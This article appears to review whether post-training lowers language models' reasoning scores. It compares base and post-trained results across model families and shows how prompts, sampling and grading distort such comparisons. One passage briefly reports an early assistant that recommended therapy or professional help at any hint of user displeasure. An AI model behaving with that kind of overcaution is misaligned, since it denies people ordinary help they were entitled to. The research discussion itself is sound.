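# Does post-training damage reasoning? How the harm is measured across model families

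## What post-training does and where the idea of an alignment tax came from

During pretraining, a developer trains a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of web pages, books and code. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Since about 2021, researchers have reported several kinds of losses from post-training: lower scores on reading, mathematics or reasoning tests, confidence that no longer matches accuracy, and less varied answers. Some of these losses are real, while others result from how people ran the tests.

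One prompt illustrates the difference between a base model and an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked two OpenAI models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, replied with three more writing prompts, including one about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. InstructGPT, the assistant they had made from GPT-3, wrote the story. GPT-3's reply makes sense as text prediction, since writing prompts often appear in lists on the web. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation for a similar failure in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

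### The stages of post-training

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and assembled roughly 13,000 training prompts with answers the contractors had written. SFT raises the probability that the model π gives the example answer y* to each prompt x, by minimising −log π(y*|x).

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses judgements of which answer is better. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The difference between two answers' rewards represents the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the assistant so that its answers earned higher rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning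 from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but uses no reward model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes it as fitting the assistant directly to the preference data.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, rather than a person, checks whether the answer is right. In GRPO, one common algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the update moves it towards the answers that score above the group's average and away from those below (summarised in Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*). Current recipes combine these stages, often in several rounds, which makes it hard to attribute a change to any one of them.

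### The RLHF objective

The early claims of damage concern RLHF, so its objective is worth writing out. In words: make the expected reward as high as possible, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here D is the set of training prompts, y an answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

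$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the starting model's, taken over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

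The objective's known best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). (Dierking and colleagues write the same formula with β as the inverse of the β used here.) With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies an answer's odds by e³, about 20, so small preferences in the training data can become near certainties in the model. But the formula only reweights answers that the starting model could already produce, and it does not delete any ability outright.

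The formula covers only the prompts in D. If D consists of customer requests, the penalty doesn't directly limit how much the model changes on French text or sports statistics, and an update made for one kind of prompt changes weights used for all the others. The penalty can also be tiny. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its weight at 0.001 and saw divergences that typically stayed below 100, so it typically subtracted at most about 0.1 from the reward. On their reward scale, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% preference for the higher-scoring response, compared with 50% when scores are equal. They suspected they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

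### From a phrase to a measurement

The phrase "alignment tax" is older than these experiments. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines it broadly, as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The worry was that people would be tempted to use a badly behaved system if it were noticeably more capable than a well-behaved one.

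In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave "alignment tax" the narrower sense it now has in papers on language models, which is ability lost as a side effect of training a model to be helpful or safe. Their test used no human feedback. They gave the model a prompt of about 4,600 words containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. In a variant called context distillation, they trained the model to reproduce its prompted behaviour without the prompt. They then compared scores with and without the intervention, on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

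On two sets of Python problems, the prompt made the small models clearly worse and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. Even in this first measurement of the tax, the formatting of the Lambada questions changed scores far more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues cautioned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more.

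InstructGPT was a heavier intervention, and it did lower scores more. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks, both zero-shot (the question alone) and few-shot (the question preceded by worked examples). Later papers most often cite the losses on four of these tests. In SQuAD v2, the model must answer a question from a passage or say that the passage doesn't contain the answer. DROP requires counting, comparing and simple arithmetic over a passage, so it is the closest of the four to a reasoning test. HellaSwag requires picking the most sensible continuation of a scene, and the fourth test is French-to-English translation. F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference text, on a scale of 0 to 100.

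| Test, 175-billion-parameter models | Prompt | GPT-3 (base) | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
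| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The PPO column is plain RLHF, and the drops are large: almost 18 points on few-shot SQuAD, 13 on few-shot translation. The last column shows the remedy. PPO-ptx mixes ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning updates, which adds one term to the objective:

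$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

In this term, x is a passage of pretraining text, and γ controls how much weight training gives to predicting such text while the model learns to score well with the reward model. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 for every model size. Adding the term roughly doubled the training time. It brought few-shot SQuAD scores back to GPT-3's level and raised HellaSwag scores above it, but translation scores remained three to five points below GPT-3's.

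OpenAI also tried the simpler fix of increasing β, but it did not work. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference model, raising the penalty to 100 times its default sharply reduced the reward, and SQuAD and DROP scores still did not recover. This is roughly what one would expect if the damage happens on text that the penalty does not cover. Longer training also lowered the scores. When OpenAI doubled the length of training on the small model, even with the pretraining mix included, SQuAD and DROP scores that had started above GPT-3's ended slightly below.

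The zero-shot score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT alone, and the pretraining mix barely helped. But with four worked passages in the prompt, the same SFT model scored 35.9, slightly better than GPT-3, so SFT had not removed the ability from the weights.

### Small models lose, large models gain?

Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reached a much more optimistic conclusion a month after the InstructGPT paper. They ran RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness on seven model sizes, without mixing in pretraining data, and averaged accuracy over a set of standard tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models got worse, which the team described as "severe" alignment taxes. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved in zero-shot testing and held level in few-shot testing. The team's answer to whether alignment training compromises ability in large models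 was an "almost-categorical no".

Nearly all the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were trained on judgements of text unlike their own, which may explain part of their loss. The multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. On Python problems, the large RLHF model beat its base model with either one attempt or a hundred, even after the team picked the best sampling settings for each. But when given a prompt with a couple of code examples, the base model did slightly better than the RLHF model, so some of the "alignment bonus" came from the base model lacking a good prompt.

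Model size alone doesn't expline which models lose performance either. In OpenAI's few-shot results, the 175-billion-parameter model lost more points under plain PPO than the 1.3- or 6-billion-parameter model did on all four of the tests above. The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, because their training recipes differed in many ways and so did their tests. OpenAI's worst losses came on tests where the model writes its own answer and software compares the words with a reference, whereas Anthropic used mostly multiple-choice tests. Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself.

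The result that people most often quote against the tax comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on the GPT-4 base model and on GPT-4 after RLHF. The averages were 73.7% and 74.0%, and the individual exam scores in the report do average to those figures. The prompt was fair to the base model, since it looked like a printed answer key, with five solved problems followed by the new one, a document that a text predictor can simply continue. OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of sampling those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. (Calibration is another matter, and there the report's own plot shows a loss after RLHF.)

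Scores on individual exams changed much more than the averages did. Fifteen fell and thirteen rose. SAT Math fell from 91.4% to 86.2% and AP Calculus from 66.7% to 57.8%, while GRE Quantitative rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. AMC 12, a mathematics competition, rose from 20% to 32%, but that is only three more correct answers out of 25. Much of this movement is probably noise, but separate research supports one of the declines. The score on MKSAP, a set of questions for physicians, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, and *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a gap of similar size on a wider set of medical tests, with the base model 3 to 5% ahead of the released one across 14 datasets. Average exam scores can therefore stay the same despite a modest loss in one field.

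### Four meanings of a lower score

When an assistant scores lower than its base model, the ability may be gone from the weights, so that no prompt, amount of sampling or brief retraining brings it back. People tend to assume this when they read that post-training "damages" a model, but it is the hardest explanation to establish. The nearest candidate in the early results is translation under plain PPO, which stayed 13 points down even with fifteen example translations in the prompt. OpenAI trained another model with the pretraining mix and did not report trying to repair the damaged one, so even this case doesn't show whether the ability was gone. In its blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company reasoned that RLHF mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is a decent argument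 that RLHF teaches little, but the translation scores fell within the same small budget, so it is a poor argument that RLHF destroys little.

A low score can also mean that the test did not elicit an ability the model has. This can happen to either model in a pair. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a certain list did in a short program. In the sample they printed, it replied with four multiple-choice options and no answer, though it answered the question about half the time. Scoring that sample as a failure would make post-training look better than it is. Among post-trained models, Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant, with DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, on recall of medical codes. R1 led by 23.7 percentage points when both answered directly, but by only 7.5 when both were prompted to work down the hierarchy of codes before answering.

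Light training can also reverse what looks like inability. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned models towards one side of two-option questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. As training went on, the models increasingly picked that side's option even when the prompt told them to follow the other side. Some of these models could still argue the other side in free-form answers, though further training weakened that too. In most failures, the model could not recognise which answer fitted the requested view (a "can't" failure), rather than recognising it and still giving the other one (a "won't" failure). A little further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost behaviour.

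A developer may also have accepted a lower score on purpose. An assistant that declines a question about poisons, as its developer intended, scores zero on it. Training can make a model too cautious, however. Bai and colleagues found that early versions of their assistant recommended therapy or professional help at any hint of displeasure. Caution about facts can also lower scores. When OpenAI told its 175-billion-parameter PPO model to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, 88% of its replies to a set of misleading questions were true, but only 38% were both true and informative. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, both figures were about 75%. Whether declining to answer counts as a loss depends on what one wants from the model.

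Finally, the test may have mismeasured the model. One sample question for DROP asks which age group in a town had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". An assistant that replies "The age group 25 to 44 had the second most people" is right, but its F1 score, based on plain word overlap, is about 0.43. According to Bai and colleagues, such errors are to be expected because RLHF narrows the range of a model's outputs, so the model may hardly ever produce any of the answers that a rigid format permits. Their example was a test of gender bias built on sentences such as "The CEO was a". The RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the plain ones to continue with a gendered word, so the test measured mostly noise. Errors can also inflate the assistant's score, for instance when test questions have leaked into its training data.

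A single drop can combine all of these. Separating them requires a paired comparison, in which the base model and the assistant made from it answer the same questions under conditions that suit each. Most leading laboratories do not release their base models, and the medical comparison was possible only because its researchers obtained special access to GPT-4's base model. The paired evidence therefore comes mainly from open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo, whose developers often publish downloadable weights for both the base model and the assistant. But Zhang and colleagues point out that comparisons between released variants are observational, because each recipe may combine several stages. To attribute a loss to SFT or reinforcement learning in particular, researchers have to run the training themselves and change one thing at a time.

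## Reasoning scores of base models and their post-trained versions

In a paired comparison, the scores depend on the two models and on the test conditions: the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the way the tester samples answers, and the way software finds the final answer in the text. Write S(m, c) for the score of model m under conditions c. If a researcher tests the assistant under conditions a and the base model under conditions b, the gap splits into two parts:

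$$S(\text{post},a)-S(\text{base},b)=\big[S(\text{post},a)-S(\text{base},a)\big]+\big[S(\text{base},a)-S(\text{base},b)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of training with the conditions held fixed, and the second is the effect of the conditions on the base model. Researchers can't tell how much of the gap comes from each unless they run the base model under conditions a.

Testing both models under identical conditions removes differences in setup, but the shared setup can still favor one model. A prompt that demands a strict output format suits the post-trained model, while a page of solved exercises suits the base model. Researchers can instead find the best prompt for each model separately, which measures how well each can do rather than how it responds to one particular prompt.

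Some tests avoid much of the difficulty by reading the probability of each answer letter directly, without having to sample an answer or find it in a paragraph. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) did this for models with open weights in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, averaging over different orders of the options. They tested knowledge of US population statistics, with questions such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. Instruction tuning made some models a little better and others a little worse, with no substantial change overall. Reasoning tests are harder to run this way because the model usually has to write out its steps first.

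### Eight pairs with twenty attempts each

A much stronger claim of damage came from Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) at M42, a health-technology company in Abu Dhabi. Their paper, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested eight pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM, DeepSeek and Kimi families, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the team counted a question as solved if at least one answer was right, a measure called pass@20.

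The comparison used four tests. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems, and Math-500 has 500 problems at a more advanced level. Math-Perturb Hard has 279 problems altered so that the familiar solution no longer works. MedCalc has about a thousand clinical calculations, such as drug doses and risk scores. Most prompts asked the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought.

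On GSM8K without worked examples, the base model scored higher than its post-trained version in seven of the eight pairs. Llama3-70B had the biggest gap, 32.67 points. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the post-trained version in the other four, and no base model led by more than four points.

| GSM8K, pass@20 (%) | Base, no examples | Post-trained, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Post-trained, 8 examples |
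|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Munjal and colleagues took this as a sign that instruction-tuned models rely on specific prompting patterns rather than intrinsic reasoning, but the post-trained models' zero-shot scores are too strange to support that interpretation. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, beat Kimi-K2, which is more than a thousand times larger, by 17 points on grade-school arithmetic. Four assistants ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters all scored between 67% and 70% on that test. Under the standard grader, the same four solved between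 73% and 95% of Math-500, a harder test. Kimi-K2 solved 94% of the advanced problems and 68% of the grade-school ones.

An outside measurement of Qwen3-8B makes its low score in the M42 study even harder to believe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, measured Qwen3-8B at 82.3% on MATH, the competition set from which Math-500 comes, with no worked examples and one answer per question. In the M42 study, the model scored only 67.9% on much easier problems, with twenty attempts.

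The most likely explanation is that the zero-shot GSM8K test failed to credit many correct answers. The assistants had to return their reasoning and their answer as two fields of a JSON object, a format that software can read, and eight worked examples may have helped them put the answer where the software looked for it. This is a guess, because the team manually audited outputs from Math-500, not GSM8K. But a model that scores 91.5% after reading eight examples has not lost the ability to do grade-school arithmetic.

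### Twenty attempts against little more than one

Munjal and colleagues also generated the twenty answers differently for the base and post-trained models in each pair. For base models, they used CoT decoding, which starts one answer from each of the twenty most probable first tokens and then always picks the most probable next token. For post-trained models, they sampled twenty times at a temperature of 0.05.

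Temperature controls how random sampling is. At temperature T, the chance of drawing a token with probability p is proportional to p^(1/T), so at 0.05 the exponent is 20. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the odds between them are normally 1.5 to 1, but at this temperature they are about 3,300 to 1 (1.5²⁰). Small differences can still build up over a long answer, but many of the twenty samples will be nearly identical.

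The base model effectively had about twenty independent attempts, while the post-trained model often had little more than one. A model that is right 20% of the time has a 99% chance of being right at least once in twenty independent attempts, but only a 20% chance if all twenty answers are copies of the first.

The team also extracted answers differently for the two kinds of model. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the first final answer from each base model's text, while the assistants had to supply valid JSON, with a software library to fix broken brackets. In the notation above, both bracketed terms can contribute to the difference in scores, and the study reports only their sum. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, where they make no causal claims about instruction tuning and leave the use of identical sampling on both models to future work.

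### The clinical calculations

On MedCalc, the base models outscored their post-trained versions in six of eight pairs with no worked example and in seven of eight with one. Here the example did not help the large post-trained models catch up. Kimi-K2's deficit grew from 6 points to almost 15, and Llama3-70B's from 7 to 19.

| MedCalc, pass@20 (%) | Base, no example | Post-trained, no example | Base, 1 example | Post-trained, 1 example |
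|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 61.9 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 43.7 |
| Llama3-3B | 62.1 | 28.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 | 56.8 | 72.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 60.2 | 79.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.7 | 44.9 | 61.6 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 89.4 | 74.8 |

The totals don't show that the base models' gains varied by type of question. With one example, Kimi-K2's base model led by 28 to 35 points on risk, severity and diagnosis scores, but by only 9 on laboratory values and 2 on physical measurements. Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the same pattern on a smaller scale. Clinical scores for risk, severity and diagnosis are usually whole numbers, often small ones, which rewards varied guessing. If a score had eight equally likely values, twenty random guesses would include the right one 93%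 of the time. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 93.3% on diagnosis with no example, but 5% on dates. A model that small is unlikely to be so good at diagnosis and so bad at dates, so guessing probably explains much of its diagnosis score.

Some of the MedCalc numbers are probably also copying errors. The zero-shot base scores for SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, two unrelated models, match to the second decimal in six of the seven categories, and the totals differ by about two questions in a thousand. These two models also have the largest reported losses after post-training, 22.6 and 33.1 points. If the Llama3-3B score were right, that base model would score ten points higher than the base version of Llama3-70B, and its score would drop 16 points when the prompt included an example.

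In a second duplicate, the base scores of Qwen3-8B with no example match those of Qwen3-0.6B with one example, in every category and in the total. The assistant scored higher than the base model in both comparisons, so this error, unlike the first, may make post-training look better than it is. The submission history of Munjal and colleagues' paper lists only one version, dated 19 January 2026, which contains both duplicates.

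The team also tried a "direct" prompt, without the instruction to think step by step. The score of the post-trained version of Kimi-K2 fell to 38.0%, and the team concluded that post-trained models depend more on the structure of the prompt. But all eight base models have identical scores under both prompts, which suggests that the team ran them once and used the results twice. If so, the experiment varied the prompt only for the post-trained models.

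### Two graders on Math-500

Math-500 answers often contain fractions and other typeset mathematics, so the grading software has to check whether two different strings mean the same thing. Munjal and colleagues scored the same outputs with a standard rule-based grader and another program, Math-Verify. The table gives the post-trained model's score minus the base model's, in points.

| Math-500, pass@20 | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
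|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The only two large losses nearly or completely disappear when the grader changes. Qwen3-14B's falls from 10.8 points to 0.8, and Qwen3-8B's from 12.4 to zero. Kimi-K2's difference changes sign, but 0.4 points is two questions out of 500, too few to show a gain or a loss. Math-Verify also makes mistakes. In one case that the team checked by hand, it rejected a correct fraction because of a typesetting command, and in another both graders rejected the answer "C" because the answer key had it in parentheses.

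The gains are much more reliable than the losses. In five of the eight pairs, the post-trained model scored higher than its base model under both graders, even though the paper describes the same low-temperature sampling for all post-trained models. That sampling puts them at a disadvantage, so it can't explain their gains. Llama3-3B's gain of more than 30 points is the most reliable large result in the study, and it goes against the study's headline finding.

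For Math-Perturb Hard, Munjal and colleagues reported scores for four post-trained models and no base models. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 78.0% on Math-500 to 39.8% on the altered problems under the standard grader, and from 84.4% to 68.1% under Math-Verify. Some of the drop may come from memorised solutions, and some from the altered problems being harder. Without the base models' scores, the drop doesn't show whether post-training made the models more brittle.

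### Scores stage by stage

Mathematics results look very different in reports from developers who publish a score after every stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues made two kinds of assistant from each Olmo 3 base model: Think models, which write a long reasoning trace before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both kinds went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, which included RLVR. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a mixed set of 23 reasoning tasks.

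| Accuracy (%) | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Think 7B | 40.0 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| MATH, Think 32B | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| MATH, Instruct 7B | 40.0 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| MATH, Instruct 32B | 43.8 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| BBH, Think 7B | 63.5 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| BBH, Think 32B | 77.6 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| BBH, Instruct 7B | 63.5 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
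| BBH, Instruct 32B | 77.6 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

The base column comes from a separate set of tests designed for base models, so the change in score from base to SFT reflects both the training and the different test conditions, as in the M42 study. The other three columns all used no worked examples, a temperature of 0.6, and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The standard deviation across repeated runs was about 0.25 points on MATH and 0.4 on BBH, so gains of 10 or 20 points between stages are far larger than the noise.

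Before post-training, the team gave the base model a round of "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens that included instructions and reasoning traces. During that round, the 7B model's score on MATH rose from 12.2% to 41.4%. When a modern base model reasons well, it may be partly because of data that older training methods would have saved for post-training.

The table also shows a large loss from a second round of SFT. The team trained the Instruct models from the Think models' SFT checkpoints, on answers with the reasoning traces removed. At 7B, this cut MATH from 94.4% to 65.1% and BBH from 84.1% to 51.0%, under the same test conditions. Most of the drop probably came from the model no longer writing long solutions, as its developers intended. The earlier training still helped in a test on an intermediate 7B model, where versions first trained to think scored 65.9% on MATH after Instruct SFT,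 against 60.3% for the others. DPO and reinforcement learning later recovered much of the Instruct models' loss.

One of the team's experiments trained the same model on the same answers in two different ways. The model was a 7B Think model that had finished SFT, and the answers came from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. When the team trained the model to imitate the answers, its scores fell on all ten tests. The average dropped from 70.3 to 64.5, and the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition dropped from 71.0% to 61.0%. The team suspects that the new answers were worse than the data the model had already learned from. When they instead used the answers in DPO, as the preferred choice over answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the average rose to 72.9. Post-training can therefore lower reasoning scores, but a developer who tests every stage will usually discard a version that got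 worse, so published tables of final models tend to leave these cases out.

Ettinger and colleagues also ran both sets of tests on eight model pairs from other developers and two from the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo 2 family. The scores here for post-trained models are from answers given without a thinking mode.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH, base | MATH, post-trained | BBH, base | BBH, post-trained |
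|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.9 | 71.0 | 54.7 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.7 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.6 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38.8 | 51.5 | 74.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.0 | 87.4 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.1 | 30.1 | 49.6 | 43.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 31.0 | 49.2 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 13.1 | 21.9 | 48.1 | 42.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 17.4 | 36.2 | 58.8 | 57.0 |
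| Granite 3.3 8B | 27.9 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 61.2 |

All ten models scored higher on MATH after post-training, by between 9 and 40 points. On BBH, seven of the ten scored lower, though four of those drops were under three points and could easily come from the change of test. Gemma 2 27B lost almost nine points, and the small OLMo 2 and Apertus models lost about six each. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3 8B scored 84.4% on BBH, well above its base model, so its small deficit depends on how long it is allowed to think. Developers have put a great deal of training data into mathematics, so the gains on MATH don't show that every kind of reasoning improved.

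### Which results can both be true

Munjal and colleagues' GSM8K scores with eight examples are consistent with the developers' tables. A large base model can solve a problem in one of twenty varied attempts but fail on the first. Post-training can raise the share of correct first answers without making any new problem solvable. In that case, a base model with twenty attempts would match or slightly beat a post-trained model with little more than one. Whether reinforcement learning does only this is a separate dispute, and testing it requires many attempts from both models, sampled in the same way.

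A model can also improve a lot on MATH and decline modestly on BBH, because the tests contain different mixes of tasks and training rarely covers them evenly. This may explain Gemma 2 27B's results, but its loss may equally come from the missing worked examples, as GPT-3's loss on DROP did.

Post-training can't have removed a third of Llama3-70B's grade-school mathematics ability, because eight examples bring the score back to 91.5%. The MedCalc results are still unresolved, because the large models' deficits persist even with an example in the prompt. Llama3-70B's deficit is 19 points, with losses on laboratory values and physical measurements as well as on the scores that are easy to guess. Varied sampling could explain all or only part of the MedCalc deficits. Running CoT decoding on the eight assistants, with the same program extracting the answers, would do much to settle the question.

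## How prompts, answer formats and grading change the comparison

A tester makes about half a dozen choices in getting from a test question to a score, and most of them can favour one model of a pair over the other. These choices arise, for example, with a question that *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) took from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It asks for Anna's average speed when she ran 100 metres, and the right answer is B, 5 m/s.

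### From the prompt to the score

The tester can give the model the bare question or wrap it in a chat template, which marks whose turn it is. Post-trained models were trained on examples in a template and tend to do worse without one. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared three prompts: the template with a mathematics instruction, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models were less accurate without the template.

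Some base models do the opposite. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math base models did best with no template at all, with average scores about 60% higher than with four worked examples. They suspected that Qwen's pretraining data had included questions and answers run together as plain text. A tester who applies the chat template to both models for the sake of fairness handicaps a base model like this one. Some of what reinforcement learning then seems to teach may be how to cope with the template. (The template also affects how confident and how varied the answers are.)

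Worked examples mostly help the base model. They show it that an answer comes next, how long the answer should be and where the final result goes, all of which the post-trained model has already learned. But examples can also help a post-trained model, as the DROP and GSM8K results showed.

Evaluators must also choose between option letters and free text. If software only compares the probabilities of the letters, the model has to answer before it has written any working. This hardly matters for the question about Anna's speed, which takes a single division, but it matters a great deal for a problem with five steps. The effect is probably larger for a model trained to write those steps out.

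When a model writes freely, its reply ends when the model stops on its own or reaches a token limit. A low limit cuts off long solutions before they reach an answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed models whose developers had tested them with limits anywhere from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Base models often keep writing after they answer, because pretraining doesn't teach them to stop there. When Lyu tested the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly every reply ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens.

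Stopping rules can hurt assistants' scores too. Hugging Face, which ran a public ranking of open models, admitted in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that its GSM8K test had ended each answer at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models. A reply that opened with "Let's work through this step by step:" would have ended there.

A program called an answer extractor then looks for the final answer in the text. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, ended its reply to Anna's question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning ended with the letter B inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a result. An extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong and the trained model right, although both gave the same answer.

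Finally, software compares the extracted answer with the key. In the M42 study, two apparent losses nearly disappeared when the team switched graders.

### A wrong answer can be a likely continuation

Better software can't fix every problem with testing base models. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue that testers treat a base model's output as an attempt at the right answer, even though the model wasn't trained to give one. A base model continues text, and the text after "Answer:" in a textbook is sometimes a mistake that the author wants to discuss.

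Their example is a multiple-choice question that a base model continues with "C. The answer is incorrect because...". The full continuation is sensible teaching material, but a test that reads only the first token records C as the model's answer and marks it wrong, even if the rest of the reply would have explained the error correctly. A base model may also follow "C" with a question about whether that answer is true or false. Better pretraining data doesn't remove the problem, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. In one open pretraining corpus, Chan and colleagues found a passage demonstrating a common mistake about supply and demand, and another showing how a student might get a Bayesian inference problem wrong.

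Post-training changes the text that usually follows the assistant's marker. In supervised fine-tuning, that text is supposed to carry out the instruction successfully every time, so testers have better reason to count a wrong answer as a failure.

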